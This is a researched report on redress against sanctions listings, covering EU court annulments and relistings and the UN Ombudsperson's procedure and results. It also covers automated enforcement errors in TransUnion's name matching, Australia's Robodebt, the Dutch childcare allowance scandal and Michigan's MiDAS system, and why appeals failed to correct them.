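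An EU judgment does not remove anyone from the UN list either. In April 2021, Aisha Qadhafi, who was under the UN's Libya sanctions, persuaded the General Court to annul the EU's travel restrictions on her. The UN kept its own travel ban on her for another two and a half years.

The litigation was a slow and expensive way to correct one possible mistake, but it was much more effective as pressure on the Security Council. Biersteker and van den Herik describe the lawsuits by Kadi and others as a "legitimacy crisis" for UN sanctions. They report that the Council set up the Focal Point during the period of the first Kadi judgments, and the Ombudsperson after the Focal Point failed to meet the European courts' demands.

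### Annulled and listed again

EU courts also apply the 2013 test to the EU's own sanctions lists. The recent cases show a weakness in the remedy, since an authority that loses can list the same person again.

Dmitry Pumpyanskiy chaired the Russian metals company TMK and was president of another large group, Sinara. The EU listed him on 9 March 2022, soon after the invasion of Ukraine, and he resigned from both boards the same day. The sanctions on him lapse unless the EU Council renews them, which it has done about every six months. The General Court of the European Union (2025) recounts that it upheld the original listing but ruled against a renewal in June 2024, because the EU Council could not show that he was still a leading businessman. That renewal had already expired in March, and another had replaced it. The court annulled the replacement in April 2025, almost seven months after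 it had expired. By then the EU Council had renewed the sanctions twice more.

The EU Council barely changed its reasons for listing Pumpyanskiy. It dropped his vice-presidency of a business association, added an investment company that he owned, and later described his ownership in the past tense. Some of the new evidence was thin. The EU Council argued that he had hosted President Putin at a train factory belonging to Sinara, where he had replied to Putin in a few words. The judges found that he had attended as head of a regional business association, and that the EU Council had taken a single sentence out of context.

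He won for the third time on 10 September 2025, five days before the latest renewal was due to expire. His lawyers told Euronews (2025) that another listing on essentially the same record would raise "serious rule-of-law concerns". In March 2026, however, the Court of Justice of the European Union announced in *War in Ukraine* (2026) that it had confirmed the freeze on Pumpyanskiy and four others, in an appeal about his original listing. The EU was apparently entitled to list him in 2022, but it could not prove that he still belonged on the list after he had left his companies.

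This can happen because EU courts judge each listing on the facts and evidence the authority had when it adopted the listing. The rule protects listed people, since the authority cannot justify a bad decision with evidence it finds later. But it also means a judgment does not settle the next renewal. The authority can use the later evidence in a new decision, and it can reuse old evidence if the reasons are the same and circumstances have not made it out of date.

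Mikhail Gutseriev, a Russian businessman whom the EU sanctioned in 2021 over his links to the Belarusian government, has had a similar experience. Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers represented him, reports that in October 2025 the General Court annulled his 2024 listing because the EU Council had not updated its assessment of him. Global Sanctions' *EU Court annuls Mikhail Gutseriev's February 2025 Belarus listing* (2026) describes his second victory. The Council had dropped three of its original grounds in 2025, and the court found the rest outdated or unproven. Belarus had nationalised his potash project in 2023, and the evidence about his energy business dated from 2020. He remained under sanctions because the EU had listed him again in February 2026 on the same basis as in 2025.

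Some relisting is legitimate. The 2008 judgment allowed the EU to fix its procedure and try again, and a person who was wrongly listed one year may give good grounds for a listing the next. But when decisions last six months and lawsuits take longer, an authority can lose every case and still keep the sanctions in force. The person has to keep suing. Roman Abramovich, the former owner of Chelsea football club, lost in 2023 and 2025 and then went back to court over two more renewals, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026).

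### How many people sue

Biersteker and van den Herik count 51 legal challenges to UN listings since 2000, in countries including Canada and the Central African Republic. Kadi appears four times in their list because he also sued in Turkey and the United States. Even counting repeat lawsuits, 51 is a small number for more than two decades of sanctions. The UN had 864 listings in force in 2024, and many of the people and bodies on its lists have presumably never had the money or the lawyers for a case like Kadi's.

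Eighteen challenges predate the Ombudsperson's office, which began work in 2010, and all but one of them concerned the 1267 Committee's terrorist list. Of the 33 since then, 14 concerned terrorism listings and 19 concerned other UN sanctions, such as those on Iran, Libya and North Korea. Biersteker and van den Herik report no challenges to the terrorist list since 2016, although their own list of cases includes an appeal that ended in 2017. They take the decline as a sign that the Ombudsperson is effective and that courts increasingly accept the office as a place to seek redress. People under the other sanctions cannot appeal to the Ombudsperson and have continued to sue.

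## How does the UN Ombudsperson review a listing, and how well does it work?

In December 2009, fifteen months after the Court of Justice annulled the freeze on Kadi's money, the Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in resolution 1904. The Ombudsperson is an independent reviewer with a small staff who examines requests from people and organisations to be removed from the UN's ISIL and Al-Qaida list, the successor to the list of bin Laden's associates. At first, the Ombudsperson could only gather information, hear the listed person and set out the arguments for the 1267 Committee, and any of the Committee's fifteen member governments could still refuse the request. In resolution 1989 of June 2011, the Council let the Ombudsperson recommend an outcome and made a recommendation to delist very hard to reject. The current rules are in an annex to resolution 2734 of June 2024, which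 extended the office for three years.

### From petition to decision

A listed person writes directly to the Ombudsperson and does not need a government's support. The petition has no strict form. A lawyer is optional, and petitioners had lawyers in 64 of the first 111 cases, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024). Someone whose earlier petition failed must provide relevant information that the first review did not consider. The Ombudsperson then sends the petition to the committee, and the time limits for the review start to run.

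The Ombudsperson first spends four months gathering information, or six with an extension. The office asks for information from the committee's members, the state that proposed the listing (the designating state), the petitioner's country of nationality or residence, and any other government that may have relevant information. It sent 29 requests for the four cases it accepted between September 2023 and March 2024. It also searches public sources and consults the Monitoring Team, experts who advise the committee. If the designating state does not oppose the petition, the Ombudsperson can shorten this stage.

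The Ombudsperson then holds a dialogue with the petitioner for two months, which can be extended to four. The Ombudsperson puts the allegations and questions to the petitioner and usually travels to the petitioner's country, meeting officials there before the interview. The office considers a face-to-face interview critical for judging someone's credibility and state of mind, but one isn't always possible. One government said it would stop the Ombudsperson from meeting the petitioner if he came, so he and the petitioner spoke by video (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2021). In a more recent case, direct contact was too dangerous, so the Ombudsperson interviewed a relative and a lawyer instead.

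The Ombudsperson then writes a comprehensive report, which contains the evidence, his analysis and a recommendation to delist the petitioner or keep the listing. The report goes to the committee and, since 2024, at the same time to the designating state, the home state and any government that supplied substantive information. The Ombudsperson presents it at a committee meeting. Governments outside the committee that took part in the case can attend and comment, but they leave before the members deliberate.

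After the decision, the petitioner receives a copy of the report in which the office has redacted only security-sensitive material. The office and the committee began doing this informally in 2021, and the Council later wrote it into resolution 2734. Earlier petitioners got a summary of the analysis. Nobody else outside the process sees the report. The UN publishes the names of people it delists but never those of petitioners it turns down.

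Two recent cases show how long a review takes. The petitioner in case 107 was Yassine Chekkouri. The petitioner in case 106 is anonymous because the committee kept the listing.

| Step | Case 107 (delisted) | Case 106 (listing kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Petition goes to the committee | 23 June 2023 | 26 May 2023 |
| Information gathering ends | 23 December 2023 | 26 November 2023 |
| Ombudsperson submits the report | 23 April 2024 | 26 March 2024 |
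| Ombudsperson presents the report | 21 June 2024 | 5 July 2024 |
| Committee decides | 23 August 2024 | 5 July 2024 |
| Petitioner receives formal notice | 6 September 2024 | 18 July 2024 |

Chekkouri waited 14 months from the start of the review to the decision, and two more weeks for the formal notice. Sanctions stay in force during a review, so a petitioner who should never have been listed bears the whole burden of the delay. The review was still much faster than Kadi's lawsuits, which took more than eleven years.

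### What the Ombudsperson has to decide

The Council never told the Ombudsperson how strong the case against a petitioner must be. Kimberly Prost, the Canadian judge who first held the post, chose the test that her successors still use. The test is whether there is sufficient information to provide a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. This standard is higher than bare suspicion but much lower than the one for a criminal conviction. The argument for a low standard is that the sanctions are meant to prevent attacks, not to punish anyone, and that much of the information comes from intelligence services and would never reach a criminal court.

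The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is a basis for the listing today, given all the information gathered in the review, not whether the committee was right to list the person originally. The Office of the Ombudsperson explains that it makes no assumptions about what the committee knew at the time. When the committee lists someone, it has heard only from governments. The petitioner's answers may show that the same information was never enough to establish a link with al-Qaeda or ISIL, and the office regards this as a normal result of hearing the other side.

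National court judgments, such as a petitioner's terrorism conviction or acquittal, do not settle the matter either. The Ombudsperson examines the information behind the judgment along with the review's other findings, and may reach different conclusions because the court was probably deciding a different question under a different standard.

The Ombudsperson's focus on the present helps most petitioners. Someone who worked with militants in 2001 and broke with them years ago can leave the list without claiming that the listing was a mistake. A delisting also takes the person off the current list, so petitioners avoid Pumpyanskiy's problem in the EU courts, where he won against sanctions that had already expired and been renewed.

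Petitioners and the public cannot tell from a delisting whether the UN made a mistake. One person may succeed by showing that the accusation was false, which is contestability, and another by showing that they have changed, which is recourse, but the announcement is the same for both. An EU annulment, by contrast, cancels the original listing. Ombudspersons use interviews to judge whether a petitioner has gone through what they call a disassociation process. That is reasonable to ask of a former militant, but someone who was never involved has nothing to disassociate from and has to win on the weakness of the evidence alone.

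### Reverse consensus

In resolution 1989, the Council reversed the committee's old consensus rule. If the Ombudsperson recommends delisting, the sanctions end 60 days after the committee finishes considering the report, unless all fifteen members agree within that time to keep them. One member that favours removal is therefore enough to end the sanctions, even if the other fourteen oppose it. If the Ombudsperson recommends keeping the listing, it stays.

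The one other way to stop a delisting is to send the matter to the Security Council itself, which any member can request. The ordinary voting rules apply there, and each of the five permanent members has a veto. The sanctions continue in the meantime. A permanent member determined to keep someone on the list could probably do so, but it would have to act openly and at a higher political level, against the written findings of an independent reviewer.

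The case dates show the waiting period. In case 109, the Ombudsperson presented his report on Lionel Dumont on 23 December 2024, and Dumont came off the list 60 days later, on 21 February 2025. Chekkouri waited 63 days. In cases 106, 108 and 111, the committee decided on the day of the presentation to keep the person listed.

The committee and the Council have never overturned a recommendation, so in practice the Ombudsperson decides these cases, even though the committee formally does. This record might also exist because Ombudspersons avoid recommendations that they expect powerful governments to fight. The reports are confidential, which makes this hard to test. The 31 denials by September 2024 don't settle it, because a denial could result from either a cautious reviewer or a well-founded listing. In his September 2024 report, the Ombudsperson reminded governments that he could not reveal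 which way he was leaning in a pending case and that they should not try to "influence or coax" him towards an outcome. He did not report that any government had succeeded.

### The results so far

By 26 September 2024 the office had accepted 111 petitions. The committee had decided 102 of them after a full review, granting 71 (70%) and denying 31. In granting those 71, it removed 66 people and 28 entities (companies, charities and other organisations) from the list. In four other cases the committee delisted the person before the review was finished, and one petitioner withdrew.

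Six months later, 112 petitions had been accepted and 105 decided, with 72 granted and 33 denied, according to the Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). Bahamas Customs' *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry* (2025) reproduces a UN announcement of another delisting through the Ombudsperson on 9 June 2025. This was almost certainly case 110, since the only other open case had barely begun. That would bring the total to 73 petitions granted out of 106 decided.

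The success rate of petitions has fallen steeply, which the overall rate doesn't show. The Office of the Ombudsperson (2013) had completed 34 cases by July 2013, with only two refusals and one withdrawal. By August 2018, the Office of the Ombudsperson (2018) counted 57 petitions granted and 17 refused, a success rate of just over three in four. Subtracting those figures from the March 2025 totals leaves 15 granted and 16 denied over the next six and a half years, a success rate of about half.

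Why they fell is unclear. The people with the strongest cases may have applied first, including some from the hurried listings after September 11. The office has also noted a growing number of repeat petitions from people whose earlier petitions failed. Listings from the ISIL years may rest on better evidence than the early ones, or later Ombudspersons may have been stricter. The published totals are consistent with all of these explanations, which have very different implications.

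### Why 70% is not the list's error rate

Petitioners are not a random sample of the list, so these figures do not show that about 70% of the people on it do not belong there.

The share of petitions that succeed doesn't show what share of the list is wrong. In a hypothetical list of 340 names, 34 have no reasonable basis, an error rate of 10%. If all 34 of those people petition, along with 15 people whose listings are justified, and the reviewer decides every case correctly, 34 of the 49 petitions will succeed, or 69%. If 170 of the listings had no reasonable basis, most of the people affected might not petition because they had never heard of the Ombudsperson, couldn't find a lawyer or had given up. If only 34 of them did, along with the same 15 others, the success rate would still be 69%, though half the list would be wrong.

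People who petition may have stronger or weaker cases than others on the list. A person with a strong case has more reason to apply than an active ISIL commander, but someone in prison or a war zone may be unable to apply however good their case is. A successful petition doesn't always mean the original listing was wrong, because some petitioners have changed since they were listed. A refusal means only that the information supporting the listing met a fairly low standard.

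In November 2025, the sanctions list contained 252 people and 89 entities, a total of 341 names. Successful petitioners had been removed, so the remaining names that had received a full review were mostly those whose petitions were denied. There were 33 denials, some probably of repeat petitions, so around nine in ten names on the list had never had an independent review. The Ombudsperson's record contains very little information about them.

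The committee reviews its entries periodically, but these reviews can leave plainly outdated ones in place. *United Nations' Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes Seven Entries* (2026) announces the removal of seven entries on 21 May 2026, six of them for people the list already described as dead or reportedly dead. One was for Mustafa Hajji Muhammad Khan, an al-Qaeda courier whom a drone reportedly killed in October 2012. The committee had finished reviewing his entry in November 2021 and left him on the list. Such an entry may still cause trouble for a dead man's heirs or for people with similar names, and a review that misses a reported death is unlikely to catch a subtle mistake about a living person.

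### Why so few people apply

The office received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024. It believes many listed people do not know it exists, particularly in regions such as South-East Asia. In response, it has published a booklet, briefed officials in several countries and looked for lawyers willing to work without pay. It has also urged governments to tell people that they are on the list and can petition.

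In its March 2024 report, the Office of the Ombudsperson (2024) proposed a more thorough solution, in which cases would go to the Ombudsperson automatically, without a petition. This would happen either within a set period after the committee listed someone, or when the home state did not object to delisting during one of the committee's own reviews. The office argued that this would improve due process and reduce the burden on listed people's families, who often suffer from the sanctions too. The Council left automatic referral out of resolution 2734.

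Under the proposal, the Ombudsperson would have reviewed every new listing, and the results would have come close to measuring how often the committee lists people without a sufficient basis. The extra cases would have required a much larger office, as the present one has decided only about 105 cases in fifteen years.

### Governments that do not answer

The Ombudsperson cannot compel governments to cooperate. In the two cases the office completed between March and September 2024, seven states did not reply to its requests. Others replied that they opposed delisting but gave no reasons. The office complained in March 2024 that designating states sometimes took a "hands-off" approach and supplied very little to support listings they had proposed.

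A government's silence harms petitioners less than one might expect, because the Ombudsperson does not hold it against them and may take it as a sign that no information exists that would justify the listing. But if a state keeps good evidence to itself, the Ombudsperson may recommend delisting someone dangerous because the file is incomplete. The 2013 *Kadi* judgment helps petitioners in a similar way and has the same drawback.

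Secret evidence is more difficult to handle. Although the UN has 193 members, by March 2025 the office had made 22 agreements or arrangements with governments for access to classified information, plus one for a particular case. An arrangement settles in advance what a government will show the Ombudsperson and how much of it can appear in the report, though the Ombudsperson must still respect any confidentiality limits the government sets. Without an arrangement, the two sides have to negotiate while the deadlines are running. The office maintains that fairness requires petitioners to know the core of the information against them and to have a chance to respond. But it cannot make a government agree, so a petitioner may still face allegations whose source remains hidden.

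Even a failed petition could improve the public record of why someone is on the list. The committee publishes a short narrative summary of its reasons for each listing, and the Ombudsperson tests that summary during the review. If some allegations prove weak and others are supported, the summary should change. The Ombudsperson has repeatedly asked the committee to consider such updates after it keeps a listing, because otherwise the person has to answer the old version again in any new petition.

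### An independent reviewer on a consultant's contract

Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, wrote the 2024 and 2025 reports as Ombudsperson. Because he had the legal status of a consultant, he could not carry the UN travel document that his staff used, and officials in various countries often did not recognise the certificate he had instead. For one trip, the UN Secretariat gave him an extra paper certifying that he worked there.

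The contract reflects a deeper problem, which is that the Council created an Ombudsperson but never a separate UN body for the Ombudsperson to run. The same division of the Secretariat administers both the office and the committee whose listings the Ombudsperson reviews. The Ombudsperson does not control the budget, and the staff formally report to the Secretariat. The Secretariat has promised that the staff will work only on the Ombudsperson's cases. Malanjum acknowledged that it increasingly let him manage them independently, but he pointed out that this depended on the goodwill of the current officials. Every previous Ombudsperson had raised similar concerns. A proposal to give the Ombudsperson the status of a UN official failed to win consensus in 2016, and Malanjum tried to revive it in 2024 without success.

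None of this proves that the Secretariat has influenced a recommendation, and the office's complaint is partly about appearances. The shortage of money had clearer effects. In one case during the UN's cash crisis, the Secretariat told the office that it could not pay for a trip. Malanjum had to cancel meetings with the authorities and interviews with the petitioner and a character witness, and he could not finish his report on time. The committee allowed two extra months, the petitioner agreed, and the trip eventually went ahead. Slow translation also delayed the circulation of finished reports and decisions on whether to accept petitions. Malanjum's contracts became less secure because the UN could not guarantee longer-term funding.

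On 4 March 2025 Malanjum submitted his resignation, effective 1 October, and said the early notice should give the UN time to avoid a gap. The new Ombudsperson won approval only in October 2025. The office has no deputy, so even a short vacancy matters to anyone with an open case. In case 112, the information-gathering stage was due to end on 12 July 2025. If both stages of the review had needed their usual extensions, the reviewer would have changed partway through. Malanjum had warned the petitioner about his departure.

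Even a successful petitioner gets no compensation from this process. The Ombudsperson can recommend only whether the listing should continue.

### Does the office fix the list or protect it?

The legal scholar Andrej Lang argued in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2023 that the office shows that an alternative to a court can effectively protect individuals in international law. Its record largely supports him. Governments that would never have let judges overrule the Security Council have accepted all of the Ombudsperson's recommendations, and some show the office intelligence they might withhold from a court. Most petitioners have been removed from the list. The process takes about a year and does not require a lawyer.

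Gavin Sullivan, another legal scholar, is much more critical. In *The Law of the List* (2020), he argues that the office has helped to legitimise the sanctions and entrench a system that acts against people on the basis of intelligence about what they might do. On this view, the office corrects the list but also makes such listings look lawful by adopting a standard that intelligence can satisfy, and critics of the list lose much of their leverage.

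The two sides disagree partly about what to compare the office with. It is much better than the old procedure, but measured against the *Kadi* test, it lacks a judge who can demand evidence and annul a listing from the beginning. They can also read the same facts differently. Biersteker and van den Herik saw the end of new lawsuits over the terrorist list as a sign that the Ombudsperson was working, but the lawsuits would also have stopped if Sullivan is right that the office shields the list from challenge.

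Lang's argument is more convincing for the people who petition, since most of them mainly need to get off the list. Sullivan's criticism is more persuasive about everyone else. The Ombudsperson doesn't examine how the committee came to list someone, the reports are secret, and designating states can ignore requests for evidence without penalty. Little in this process would make a government more careful about the next name it proposes. Malanjum suggested publishing redacted reports on people who had been delisted, which would let outsiders see where the evidence had failed. He recognised that governments might share less if they expected publication, and he was still discussing the idea with the committee's leadership when he announced his resignation.

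### Leaving the list without the Ombudsperson

The Security Council made the most prominent recent delisting without the Ombudsperson. Ahmed al-Sharaa once led the Al-Nusrah Front, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, and became the country's transitional president after the Assad government fell in December 2024. The Council removed him and his interior minister from the list in resolution 2799, according to a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime* (2025). A UN release carried by VisionFund (2025) dates the decision to 6 November 2025 and describes delegates welcoming efforts to clear obstacles to Syria's economic recovery. The inventors of targeted sanctions had expected political decisions of this kind, about a national leader whose position had changed.

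Designating states can also ask for a removal. Mr. Sanctions' *October 26, 2026* (2026), a post on a sanctions blog, reproduces the announcement of three such delistings on 24 October 2026. The committee had listed two of the men as regional leaders of the Al-Nusrah Front and the third, a Kuwaiti named Shafi al-Ajmi, as a fundraiser for it. The group itself was already off the list. The only reason the committee gave for the delistings was that the designating state had asked. It had kept all three men on the list after reviews in 2020 and 2022, and had kept al-Ajmi on it after another review in 2024.

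These routes can be quick when governments agree, but they depend on political interest. A shopkeeper's listing has no effect on any country's economic recovery, so governments may have little reason to take up the case. For someone like that, the Ombudsperson is the only route that does not depend on a government's willingness to act.

### People on the UN's other lists

The Ombudsperson serves only one sanctions list. People under UN sanctions on Libya, North Korea or other countries have had to use the Focal Point, which originally only passed their requests to the relevant committee. In July 2024 the Council tried to improve this by unanimously adopting resolution 2744, which Malta and the United States had drafted, according to Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024).

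Under the resolution, the Secretary-General was to appoint the Focal Point in consultation with a working group of Council members. Previously, the office was simply part of the Secretariat. The Focal Point would also follow a more comprehensive procedure for each request. The Secretariat told a United Nations budget committee that the Council aimed to improve due process significantly. But the Council did not extend reverse consensus to the other lists, so a committee member who opposes a delisting from one of them still has far more power than one who opposes a delisting from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list.

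The Council asked for the appointment to be made within three months (United Nations, 2024). An undated notice for listed people on the UN's website, *procedures for delisting*, states that the new rules will apply only once the Secretary-General has appointed someone, and that the page will be updated.

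## Why did appeals fail to stop large automated enforcement errors?

The UN terrorist list contains a few hundred names, and for years the people on it had no way to appeal. Automated systems in the United States, Australia and the Netherlands have since wronged far more people, and their errors went on for years even though anyone affected could complain, appeal or sue. The four systems described here are no longer in use, and they ran on fixed rules or risk selection, not AI agents, but they are among the best-documented cases of appeals failing on a large scale.

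### A name that looked like another name

Sanctions lists affect most people through software that compares customers' names with the lists. After the September 11 attacks, the credit bureau TransUnion began selling such a check to US lenders, according to the law firm Nixon Peabody's *Son of Spokeo* (2021). The check added an alert to the credit report of anyone whose name might match an entry on the US Treasury's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names, according to PastPaperHero's study guide *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Comparing dates of birth as well would presumably have cleared many people.

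In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit in Dublin, California. The dealership refused because his name was similar to one on the government's "terrorist list", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue* (2021). His wife bought the car in her name instead.

US law gave Ramirez a way to respond by requiring credit bureaus to show people their files and tell them their rights, so that they can correct mistakes before a lender sees them. Over seven months, TransUnion notified 8,185 people by letter that their names were potential matches. According to Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021), the plaintiffs complained that these letters broke the rules on disclosing files and summarising rights. TransUnion eventually removed the alert from Ramirez's future reports, according to the Federalist Society, but that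 did not help the other people it had flagged.

Ramirez sued on behalf of all 8,185 people and a jury awarded them $60 million, which an appeal court cut to $40 million. In 2021 the Supreme Court overturned the award by five votes to four, holding that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to outside businesses had suffered concrete harm. The other 6,332, whose alerts had stayed in TransUnion's internal files, could not claim damages in federal court, according to Midpage's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. There is a reasonable argument for the ruling, since an alert that no lender reads does its subject very little harm, but it left more than three quarters of the group with no claim until a lender saw the alert, by which time the harm would already have happened.

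### How Robodebt invented debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments it believed it had overpaid, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

A person's welfare entitlement depended on their earnings each fortnight, but the government took its earnings data from the tax office, which had annual totals. The software divided the year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

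Suppose a student works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200 a fortnight. (These rates are invented and simpler than the real ones.) She earns A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
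|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | Not claimed | A$200 |

She received the correct amount. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefit, which is A$800 over the limit and would have reduced her benefit by A$400. Over 13 fortnights, that comes to a debt of A$5,200. Averaging is reliable for someone whose earnings never change, but people usually claim unemployment benefits because their earnings have changed.

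The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the scheme's use of averaging was inaccurate and unlawful. *Robodebt failures ‘should have been obvious’ to senior public servants, judge finds* (Jenkins, 2021) reports that a judge found the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people.

### 431 rulings that nobody had to follow

Anyone with a Robodebt notice could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The first tier heard cases in private, with only the applicant present, and did not publish its decisions. Between 2016 and 2022 it questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*.

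Each ruling against averaging settled one person's debt. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, ruled against averaging in 2017, but the tribunal did not publish his reasoning, so the next person to get a debt notice could not cite it. A ruling from the tribunal's second tier would usually have been public, but somebody had to appeal to get one. People who had won had no reason to appeal, and the department chose not to.

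The manager of the appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she had not read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said her branch of 400 people could not read all of the tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year. That is about 33 decisions per person, though the staff had other work. She also had not read legal advice from 2014, before the scheme began, which warned that averaging would be unlawful.

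The Australian Government acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. The tribunal, one of those checks, had questioned the scheme's method hundreds of times, but the department did not have to apply the tribunal's reasoning to anyone except the person who had appealed.

### Repaying everything for a small mistake

Dutch parents could receive a childcare allowance from the tax office. A parliamentary committee heard evidence under oath about what happened to thousands of them, and reported its findings in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). Courthouse News quotes the committee's finding that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could be enough to start a fraud investigation. The tax office then stopped the parents' payments or ordered them to pay money back.

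The Dutch tax office applied an "all or nothing" rule, under which a family could lose its whole allowance over a fault in part of its claim. DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a mother who declared 30 extra minutes of childcare in 2010 to make up for an earlier week when she had declared too little. The tax office ruled that she had committed fraud, stopped all her benefits and demanded back all the childcare money the couple had received. It set repayments at €1,500 a month, more than she earned.

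The tax office used risk selection to decide which families to examine. A second parliamentary committee found in *Blind voor mens en recht* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2024) that the office had regarded some population groups as risks and checked them much more often. The committee said this "was no coincidence", according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

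Checking one group more often produces more accusations against it, even if its members are no less honest. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 families, and 5% of the families in each made a small mistake. If officials check 20% of the first group and 2% of the second, they will find about 100 mistakes in the first and 10 in the second. The results will seem to confirm that the first group was riskier. A parent in the first group could not show any of this from her own file, which would contain a real mistake and no information about the families nobody checked.

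Independent judges reviewed the tax office's demands and upheld them. The Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, approved the all-or-nothing approach for years, even after its consequences were known. A parent could therefore appeal on time, with a lawyer and the right documents, and still lose because the court accepted the rule itself.

Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, argued that the law had never required this. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), he said it was out of all proportion to make someone repay €10,000 because they could not justify a claim for €10. If he is right, the judges could have ended the practice without waiting for parliament to change the law. The court apologised to parents in 2021, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which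 ruined lives* (2024).

### Fraud findings by default in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced its MiDAS system in October 2013. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how MiDAS found people guilty of fraud. The judge remarked that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it applied fixed rules.

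When a claim disagreed with an employer's records, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants with online accounts had 10 days to answer, and those who used the post had 14. If they missed the deadline, the rules treated their silence as deliberate fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated elsewhere on the form that any false information was unintentional. Intent separates fraud from a mistake, but MiDAS had no way to determine it.

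MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. Claimants had to repay the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and they had 30 days to appeal to an administrative law judge. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS arranged to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

The few people who appealed did well. Judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that came before them and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to a state audit reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016).

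After a lawsuit, the agency agreed to go back over its automated fraud findings. The results are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Between October 2013 and August 2015 it had accused 49,910 people, some of them more than once. Appeals had resolved 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. Nobody had appealed in the other 62,784. When the agency reviewed those, it reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had also been involved. Together that comes to roughly 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the cases nobody had appealed. (A widely reported figure of 93% comes from an earlier batch of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).)

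A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. The accusation and penalty were wrong, though some of the debt may have been real.

Michigan's review is unusual because, unlike the UN Ombudsperson's reviews, it covered people who never appealed. It showed that a low number of appeals did not mean the decisions were sound.

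### Proving that you did not earn the money

Robodebt and MiDAS both treated an estimate as proof unless the accused person could refute it. To refute a Robodebt notice, the student in the example would need payslips or bank records for each fortnight, and the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year.

Michigan also spread income evenly across weeks. In one notice, the agency stated that Khadija Cole had earned exactly $733.45 every week for about three months in 2014, which suggests that someone had divided a total by the number of weeks. It sought $4,706 in repayment and an $18,824 penalty. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so she may not have been a false positive, but the agency had still presented an estimate of her weekly income as fact.

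The burden of proof made a large difference to the results. Partway through its review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency analysed the 6,872 findings it had reversed that year in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). The US Department of Labor had since disallowed this averaging, so the agency now dropped the accusation unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. It noted that employers were often difficult to persuade to do so. Claimants would have needed the same records to defend themselves, and they had less power than the agency to obtain them.

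A further 15% of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the missing information had arrived after the decision and was already on file. Someone could have resolved these cases without a judge by rereading the file or telephoning the claimant.

The *Kadi* test would have required the authority to prove its reasons once the person challenged them. The UK's 2025 crackdown on Child Benefit repeated the older mistake by making claimants show that they had come home when the travel data had missed their return.

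### Notices and deadlines

People can meet an appeal deadline only if they know about the decision. Many MiDAS claimants had stopped receiving benefits long before the agency accused them and no longer checked their online accounts. Teddy Broe collected benefits in 2013. In July 2014 the agency ruled against him and sent the decision to an account he had stopped using. He explained this in an appeal in April 2015, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022). The agency took his tax refunds in May and initially rejected the appeal as late, then found in his favour that November.

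The agency's first fraud notice to Michelle Davison, a questionnaire, came back as undeliverable. She gave the agency a new address the next month, but it never sent the questionnaire again. She testified that she learned of the fraud finding when she lost a tax refund. She eventually filed a late appeal and won.

Some claimants were partly responsible for missing their notices. Patti Jo Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency because she was no longer seeking benefits. But the emails were generic prompts to check an online account, and she argued that nothing in them showed the matter was important.

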